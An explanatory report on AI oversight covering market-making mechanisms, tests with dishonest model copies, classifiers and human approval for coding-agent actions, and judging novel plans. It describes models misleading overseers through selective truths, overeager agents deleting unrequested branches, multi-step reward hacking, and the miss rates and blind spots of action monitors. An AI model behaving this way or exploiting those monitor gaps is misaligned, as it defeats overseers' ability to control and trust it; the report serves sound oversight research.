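Ordinary prediction markets can pay people for information when the truth eventually comes out. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes a rule under which a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from *p* to *q* receives an amount proportional to log(*q*/*p*) if that outcome occurs. An overseer often can't wait for the outcome, or never learns it, so the new mechanism uses their final, best-informed opinion instead.

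Several copies of one AI system take turns. The first provides some information to help with the decision. The second adds information that bears on the decision or on how much the first piece was worth, and so on until a copy expects to earn nothing by adding more. The overseer then calculates the reward for piece *n*:

*R*ₙ = E[*U*(*a*ₙ) − *U*(*a*ₙ₋₁) | everything revealed] − *c*ₙ.

Here *a*ₙ is the choice the overseer would have made after the first *n* pieces, *U* is how good a choice turns out to be, *c*ₙ is the price of the information, and E[… | everything revealed] is the average the overseer expects given all they now know. The number of copies must be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to get the largest total reward.

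An example from the paper, retold here with an invented story, most clearly shows the reason for waiting until the end. An engineer puts the chance that a bridge will close next year at 0.1. An AI system has two facts that the engineer lacks. Learning that an inspector found cracks would raise the engineer's estimate to 0.4, and then learning that most of the cracks are only in the paint would lower it to 0.2. The engineer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens.

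If the engineer rewards the first fact as soon as they hear it, they believe the chance is 0.4, and the expected improvement in their score is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

If the system reveals both facts, the engineer's belief moves only to 0.2, and the expected improvement is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04.

The system earns about seven times as much by leaving out the correction. The engineer would then be misled, even though everything the system said would be true. Under the marginal value mechanism, the engineer judges both facts at the end, when they believe the chance is 0.2.

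| When the engineer judges | Cracks only | Correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.31 | not revealed | 0.04 |
| After hearing everything | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The first fact now loses points because it moved the engineer's estimate further from 0.2. A second copy earns 0.09 by supplying the correction. A first copy that predicts this scores higher by revealing both facts itself, which earns 0.04.

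Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if every copy plays its best strategy, the first gives information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the rest add nothing. A challenge is profitable only if it would survive any further reply. Among the pieces of information that can't be profitably challenged, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the overseer when considered alone.

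As with Hubinger's method, the overseer needs to make a considered judgment but doesn't need an answer of their own. The proof, however, assumes that the overseer updates their beliefs perfectly and that all the copies know the same things. If none of the copies knows that the cracks reach the steel, none of them will fix a correction that overlooks it.

### When the truth costs too much to defend

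The mechanism can fail even when the AI system knows the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample with two choices, in which the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. It could arise when an AI code reviewer reports a bug that the overseer missed:

| Latest information | Choice that now looks better | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leave the code alone | none |
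| The function fails on leap days | Fix the code | very low |
| An outside library already corrects for leap days | Leave the code alone | very low |
| A full trace shows that the live system bypasses the library | Fix the code | 100 |

The bug is real, so reporting it is the most useful thing the first copy could do. But the second copy can then refute the report at little loss to itself. A third copy would lose 100 by defending the report and would improve the decision by only 1, so the third copy stays silent. The first copy therefore expects to end up with −1 if it reports the bug, so it doesn't report it, and the overseer leaves the code as it is.

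Higher stakes would change this. If fixing the bug were worth 1,000, it would be worth obtaining the trace, and a second copy that expected to be refuted would have no reason to object. The report would then stand without anyone having to obtain the trace. The mechanism is therefore least reliable for true claims that are easy to attack but not important enough to justify a proper defence.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the overseer never loses more than the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not done so. Even if proved, this guarantee would be weak for claims that are hard to defend. In the example, it would only limit the overseer's loss to 100, when the overseer can lose at most 1 anyway.

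### Experiments with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but did not implement the training or evaluate how well the method worked.

In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested the method on 16 models. The same model played both predictor and trader. The predictor gave a claim, its reasons and a probability. The trader wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible "without making up information". The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and last predictions.

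They used five sets of two-choice questions: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; Scruples, which contains everyday moral dilemmas; CommonsenseQA 2.0; and two parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
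| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in the other 22. Individual results differed widely from the averages. Qwen 3 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while gpt-oss-120B lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came from a 17-point improvement in its largest model.

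Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results roughly fit this, with average gains of 0 points for the smallest model, 14 for the 8B model and 6 for the largest. The Llama results don't, because the 8B model became slightly worse on average and the 70B model gained most. They also report that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its own starting accuracy.

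In these experiments, unlike in the original proposal, nobody trained the predictor to predict an overseer's verdict or rewarded the trader for moving it, and no human took part. The researchers graded the answers against known labels, so the results show that a model's answers often improve after a copy of the model argues with it. They don't show whether training would settle on the truth, which is what Hubinger and Shah disagreed about.

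The stopping rule was also loose. It would count predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as stable, although the answer had changed from no to yes. The researchers assumed that both models acted in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a more direct test, which measures whether an AI earns more by telling the truth than by deceiving the overseer, and demonstrates it on debate.

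Several members of the same team later studied a more literal market in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to bet on the answers to TruthfulQA questions. The copies saw the current prices but not one another's arguments. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

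The copies added little because they tended to make the same mistakes. If *N* traders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent traders. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, this is 1.4, and even a thousand copies would be worth no more than that. Much of the correlation came from training on people's preferences between answers. In one 8B model, that stage of training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

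The researchers also instructed some copies to bet or argue against the truth. With one such copy among ten, debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. With nine, debate's accuracy fell to 44% and the market's to 60%. The market was therefore more robust to dishonest copies, but still less accurate than a single honest copy.

Shared mistakes would also weaken Hubinger's version. If the predictor and the trader overlook the same argument, the prediction stays stable because neither raises it. Using models from different families helps somewhat, but Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between the errors of such models. At that correlation, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

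## What should happen by default when an AI agent takes an unfamiliar action?

An AI agent can take thousands of actions a day, too many for anyone to debate one by one. The *default* is what happens to an action when no rule covers it and the overseer has nothing to compare it with. Computer security systems have traditionally blocked such actions, but this also stops many harmless ones. Asking a person works better if the person is attentive and knows the answer. But in a large recent test, people approving a coding agent's actions let most of the dangerous ones through. OpenAI and Anthropic now let their coding agents act freely where mistakes are easy to contain, and have a second AI model review the rest.

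### Five possible defaults

In the earlier example, an office manager expected an AI agent to delete temporary files from a full server, but the agent proposed moving ten years of archives to a different storage company. There are at least five ways to handle the proposal.

| Default | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and log | The archives move, and a record shows what the agent did | The record may come too late to help |
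| Block | The agent has to find another way | The office loses a possibly good idea |
| Ask | The manager decides first | This takes time, and the manager may not know |
| Delay | The archives move in two days unless someone objects | Nobody may look in those two days |
| Run in an isolated copy | The agent tries the move on a copy of the server | The copy can't show how the storage company will behave |

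These defaults can be combined. For example, the agent could try the action on a copy and then ask the manager about doing it for real.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing a decision to someone else is most useful before the agent has committed itself, and may become less useful as side effects build up. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors, therefore consults the supervisor before every action the agent could not undo. The supervisor can let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with another. The test penalizes the supervisor for both needless interventions and missed mistakes.

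A single check at the start would not be enough. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists eight situations in which an agent should stop or ask. Some are visible in the request, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, but others appear only after the agent starts working.

### Why security engineers block by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is *fail-safe defaults*, the principle that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to E. Glaser in 1965.

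Their main argument is that omissions are easier to detect in a list of permitted actions than in a list of forbidden ones. An omission from the first makes the system refuse a legitimate request, which people quickly notice, while an omission from the second makes it allow something it should have refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They add that the designers of a large system will always fail to think some things through, and that refusing is safer in those cases.

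A list of forbidden actions is unlikely to include an unfamiliar action, because nobody considered it beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents are built to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures. One of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* still keeps a list of things the agent must never delete.

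Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection has to be easy to use, or people will not apply it routinely and correctly. This counts against blocking too much, because people who switch off a default lose its protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

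Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss an early form of allow and log, which they call *compromise recording*. It works when people can respond to the loss. For example, an army that knows its battle plan has leaked can draw up a new one. They note that computer systems rarely used it because it was hard to guarantee that anyone would discover a break-in. They present all their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

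### Unfamiliar actions are not always harmful

An *anomaly detector* flags an agent's actions that look different from past ones. Like a cross-check, it can show that an action has no precedent but not whether the action is good. It could flag a harmless new spreadsheet formula, yet miss a disastrous deletion of the wrong folder because deleting folders is routine.

Real incidents often involve familiar commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project, from a shared server. Programmers delete branches all the time, but nobody had asked the agent to delete these. Anthropic uses an AI model as a *classifier*, which decides whether to allow or block an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having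 agreed to it. An overseer therefore has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether anyone authorised it, neither of which an anomaly detector can do.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who each labelled the same 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' κ, a version of Cohen's κ for more than two raters. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

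### How much a flag is worth

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector flags 300 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones. It has caught 80% of the harmful actions and flagged only 2.9% of the harmless ones. But because harmful actions are so rare, just 2.7% of the flagged actions are harmful. Checking all 300 at two minutes each takes ten hours a day.

The reviewer can't save much time by checking only a sample, as an overseer might with extra findings in a document, because a harmful action does its damage as soon as it runs. The flags are still useful, since a flagged action is about 27 times as likely to be harmful as the average action, and an unflagged one has only a 0.02% chance of being harmful.

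To choose a default, the overseer can compare the expected cost of each option. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, *B* the benefit lost by blocking a harmless action, and *A* the cost of asking. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

- allow: *p* × *H*
- block: (1 − *p*) × *B*
- ask: *A*

Suppose *H* is 1,000, *B* is 5 and *A* is 2. For a flagged action, the expected loss is 27 from allowing it, 4.9 from blocking it and 2 from asking, so the overseer should ask. If *A* were 10, the overseer should block the action. For an unflagged action, the expected loss from allowing it is 0.2, so the overseer should allow it.

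The table shows the cost of five policies over the whole day, with asking at 2.

| Policy | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | 10,000 |
| Block everything | 49,950 |
| Ask about everything | 20,000 |
| Block flagged actions, allow the rest | 3,460 |
| Ask about flagged actions, allow the rest | 2,600 |

Blocking everything is the worst policy here, because it stops thousands of useful actions to prevent ten harmful ones. If each harmful action did ten times as much damage, blocking everything would be better than allowing everything.

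For an unfamiliar action, *p* and *H* are guesses. The 2.7% is an average over all 300 flags, and an action unlike any of them may be much more or less dangerous. It is often easier to tell whether people could undo the action than to estimate these values. If undoing it limits the harm to 20, the average harm from allowing a flagged action is only 0.5, and the overseer should let it run. This is a good reason to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently, however unfamiliar they are.

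### The theory of agents that ask when unsure

Researchers have also studied agents that decide for themselves when to ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted system, to choose an action for them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, and it can't go back after trying one.

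Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that assumes the worst. It weights many models of the world by how probable they are. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those models. If every plan looks worthless in the worst case, it asks a mentor. It also sometimes asks when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

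Suppose the office's archives have never left its own server. One model makes the same predictions as the true one until the archives leave, and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's earlier observations can't make this pessimistic model less probable relative to the true one, since both predict the same things. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the pessimistic model into account, so it will never be the first to move the archives off the server, although the mentor may choose to.

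The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the weight the agent first gave the true model, and *c* is the gloomy model's first weight as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 10%, β has to be 99.999% to guarantee a 99% chance of protection.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking the mentor for help falls towards zero. The designers never have to specify which events are bad, but the agent is just as reluctant to cause good events that have never happened. The agent is also an idealisation, and running it would take far too much computation unless the set of models were very simple.

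*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a very large loss is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random, with a probability of *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never causes an unprecedented event before a mentor does, as long as a short enough program could recognise the event.

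### Learning from similar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach that doesn't require the agent to have models of the whole world. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

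They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. They also show that if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, an agent can learn it safely by asking. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

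Both results assume that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. If the agent copies the mentor's action from an earlier situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's by at most

*L* × (distance between the two situations),

where *L* is a fixed number. If *L* is 0.02 and the situations are 0.5 apart, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

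The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent first works out what it would do. It then looks for earlier situations in which the mentor took the same action and checks whether the closest one is too far from the current one. This also tests familiarity, but of the action and the situation together. For example, deleting a folder may be familiar in general but unfamiliar on a live server.

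The guarantee weakens as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the upper limit on the average reward lost per step shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) over *T* steps. Reducing that limit tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when *n* is 1 and 10²² times as many when *n* is 10. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it guarantees little for an agent working in a real office.

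### When the mentor does not know what to do

These guarantees mostly compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 50% chance of making a disastrous choice, an agent that does as well as the mentor is no safer. Mentors are most likely to be wrong about truly novel actions.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes reorganising the login code. It has inspected the code and found a hidden flaw that the change would expose, sometimes preventing users from logging in. The executive can't inspect the code, so asking for approval gives the decision to the party that knows less. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the best rule for handing over decisions therefore has to account for how well the other decision-maker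 is likely to do, and not just how uncertain the agent is.

A mentor has an easier job than someone who approves requests. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only has to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every catastrophic one. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person watching an agent may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have carried it out themselves.

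The office manager, for example, may not know whether the storage company is reliable but does know that deleting temporary files is safe. A yes-or-no prompt doesn't use that knowledge. The agent could ask what the manager would do instead. This would be safer, but the agent would then do what the manager already had in mind, and the office would lose any benefit of the new idea.

### Approval systems in use in 2026

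OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex can work freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run commands. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent approves or refuses the action after considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its results with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

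Anthropic's system for Claude Code, called *auto mode*, sorts actions into three groups:

1. Actions that only read or search, and any others that the user has specifically allowed, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which examines only what the first flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, as in the earlier example, about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with about 17% of the final blocks. But adding the second stage would let roughly one more harmful action through each day.

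These systems miss very different numbers of dangerous actions depending on the test. The table includes cases of *overeager* behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted, and *prompt injection*, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. The last row comes from an outside test of auto mode described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

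| System | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from cases chosen to be difficult and does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. It still gives reason for caution about unfamiliar actions, because it is often unclear whether a user would have agreed to something they never imagined.

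Blocking a harmless action does little damage in either system, because the agent is told why it was refused and can look for another way. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. In the decision rule, this makes *B* small, which favours blocking over asking. Claude sometimes responds to a refusal by asking the user for permission, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

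Neither company treats its system as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

### How approval becomes routine

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. This alone doesn't show that they are careless. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the flagged actions, because 292 of the 300 are harmless.

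A better test is to plant a dangerous action and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the real command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

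Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. People caught only six commands that auto mode had allowed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. That difference could partly reflect who chooses each mode and for what work.

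An unreliable reviewer changes the decision rule. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of harmful actions, asking costs

*A* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*,

even if the reviewer never refuses a harmless action. At the testers' 13.6%, asking about a flagged action in the worked example costs 25 instead of 2. That is barely better than allowing it, at 27, and much worse than blocking it, at 4.9. The reviewer would have to catch more than 89% of harmful actions for asking to be the best choice.

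Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the results when an automated guard chose which of the 125 actions to send to this reviewer.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when asking about everything |
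|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was less safe in all three cases, because harmless requests used up attention that should have gone to dangerous ones. This result follows largely from Turan's assumptions about how people tire, so it shows what could happen but does not measure real reviewers. The miss rates are also high partly because the actions were chosen to be hard.

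Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who let an agent do their work will, over time, become worse at noticing when it goes wrong, because they get less practice at the work themselves. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at important moments.

Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving single actions. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent while it worked, and put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. But some of them judged the result largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Most of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company, so other users may behave differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve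 fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

People also pay more attention to plans than to actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably just ask for a revision, but they still suggest that people read the plans. An overseer with limited attention may therefore do better to review a few plans carefully than hundreds of commands.

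The law still relies heavily on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and step in when necessary. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this approach is poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

### Why stopping and undoing need preparation

An overseer could reasonably allow more unfamiliar actions if it were always possible to stop the agent or undo its actions, but both depend on decisions that someone has to make in advance.

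Designers need a trigger to stop an agent automatically. A rule that halts the agent after it deletes 1,000 files won't stop it from emailing a confidential file to the wrong customer. Auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row is more general because nobody has to predict the particular action, but it still depends on the classifier recognising that something is wrong.

Stopping is not always safe either. If the manager halts the agent halfway through moving the archives, the files are split between two places, and the office's programs may not find what they need. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that withdrawing someone's access to a file while they are using it can cause serious disruption, but letting them finish may be unacceptable. The designers need to choose safe stopping points beforehand, such as after the agent has copied and checked one year's files but before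 it deletes the originals. Carrying out a larger plan in stages can also create such points.

To undo an action, the office needs an earlier copy of everything the action changed. Restoring the server from a backup would bring back the archives, but it would not delete the storage company's copies or recall an email. The backup has to exist before the agent acts, so somebody must foresee which systems the agent might affect.

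The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen describe hands control to a mentor when its own confidence falls, so it needs no list of possible disasters. This default is safe only if the mentor is available and still has a safe action to take. For example, a manager who takes over after the agent has deleted the only copy of the archives has no safe action left.

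## How can a plan without precedent be judged before it is carried out?

An overseer who approves a plan accepts its consequences, and so has to forecast them. People do this badly for unfamiliar plans, sometimes underrating them and sometimes overrating them. In one experiment, medical researchers gave the most novel research proposals lower scores. In another, reviewers gave AI-generated research ideas high scores, which fell sharply after other researchers carried the ideas out. An overseer can respond by rewarding only steps whose value they can foresee, by setting aims and limits instead of judging steps, or by trying the plan in stages. All three approaches work less well when harm appears late or cannot be undone.

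### Why every step can look harmless

An overseer can have AI systems debate a plan's sub-claims and set defaults for single actions, but a plan can also go wrong because of how its steps combine. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines some meetings every week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most refusals go to students whom the leader has a duty to supervise. The leader would object to this pattern, but not to any single refusal.

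The secretary does this by accident, but training can also teach an agent to combine steps in harmful ways. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

Suppose an AI system's plan to reduce a town's traffic has four steps:

1. Replace the old traffic counters with better ones on the main roads.
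2. Retime the traffic lights in an odd pattern that no engineer can explain.
3. Stagger the opening hours of schools and large employers for ten years.
4. Sell a third of the buses, because a flatter rush hour will need fewer.

Suppose the new timings push drivers onto side streets, which the new counters don't cover. Recorded traffic falls even though just as many cars are on the road. The old counters would have shown the diversion, and the new ones would have been accurate if the lights had stayed the same, so someone who checked either step alone would find nothing wrong.

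### A good move that looked like a mistake

An odd step can also be the best one in a plan. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in empty space on the board's fifth line. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that announcers and many of the players in the room thought the move was a mistake, and that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the move proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

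The experts changed their minds because the game continued. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, the result came within hours, and a bad move would have lost AlphaGo one game. Most plans have none of these advantages. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, when a reward may not capture what people want, a strategy that nobody understands could be a real discovery or could exploit a flaw in the reward, and people can't always tell which. The strategy's rarity doesn't settle the question either, since AlphaGo's figure of 1 in 10,000 described only what people would do and not whether they were right.

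### How people rate new ideas in advance

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. It attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or how anyone else had scored them.

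To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in published research. A proposal with 12 keywords, for example, has 66 pairs. They ranked the proposals by this share and compared the ranking with 689 of the scores, adjusting for topic, length and the author's publication record. A straight-line fit put the expected score of the most novel proposal 2.67 points below that of the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. The actual relationship was curved. A little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

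Nobody knows how good the proposals were, and the researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. The researchers think it more likely that evaluators misread ideas that didn't fit what they already knew. If so, averaging more opinions wouldn't remove the bias. Disagreement among evaluators wouldn't reveal it either, because scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for ordinary ones.

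In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours testing their idea and writing a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. An earlier study had collected scores for the same ideas as written proposals.

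| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on each measure, while the human ideas' scores fell by at most 0.6. The AI ideas finished below the human ones, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that the early scores were too high for the AI ideas, but much weaker evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones. For most measures, an idea's early score was only weakly related to its later one.

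Reviewers who read only the written idea often assumed it would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simple ones. In six projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the expensive study with human raters that the AI had proposed, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so the gap may be different for current systems.

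If the studies are taken at face value, the medical evaluators were too harsh on unfamiliar ideas and the reviewers of AI ideas were too generous. No single correction fixes both mistakes. A council that added a point to every unfamiliar plan would approve some good plans it would otherwise reject, but it would also approve more plans that only sound good. The studies differ in field and in how they measured novelty, so they don't show which mistake an overseer is making in a particular case. Passing the decision to an AI reviewer may not help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews overemphasize technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

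### Rewarding only steps that the overseer understands

Farquhar and colleagues propose training an agent so that it gains nothing by preparing a later trick. Their method is *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action that maximises

*r*ₜ + E[*r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and E[…] is the average the agent can expect from later steps. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's own forecast:

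*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

Here *A*ₜ is how much the overseer thinks the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves steps that lead somewhere useful. But because it learns only from the overseer's foresight, it has no reason to pursue benefits that the overseer can't see.

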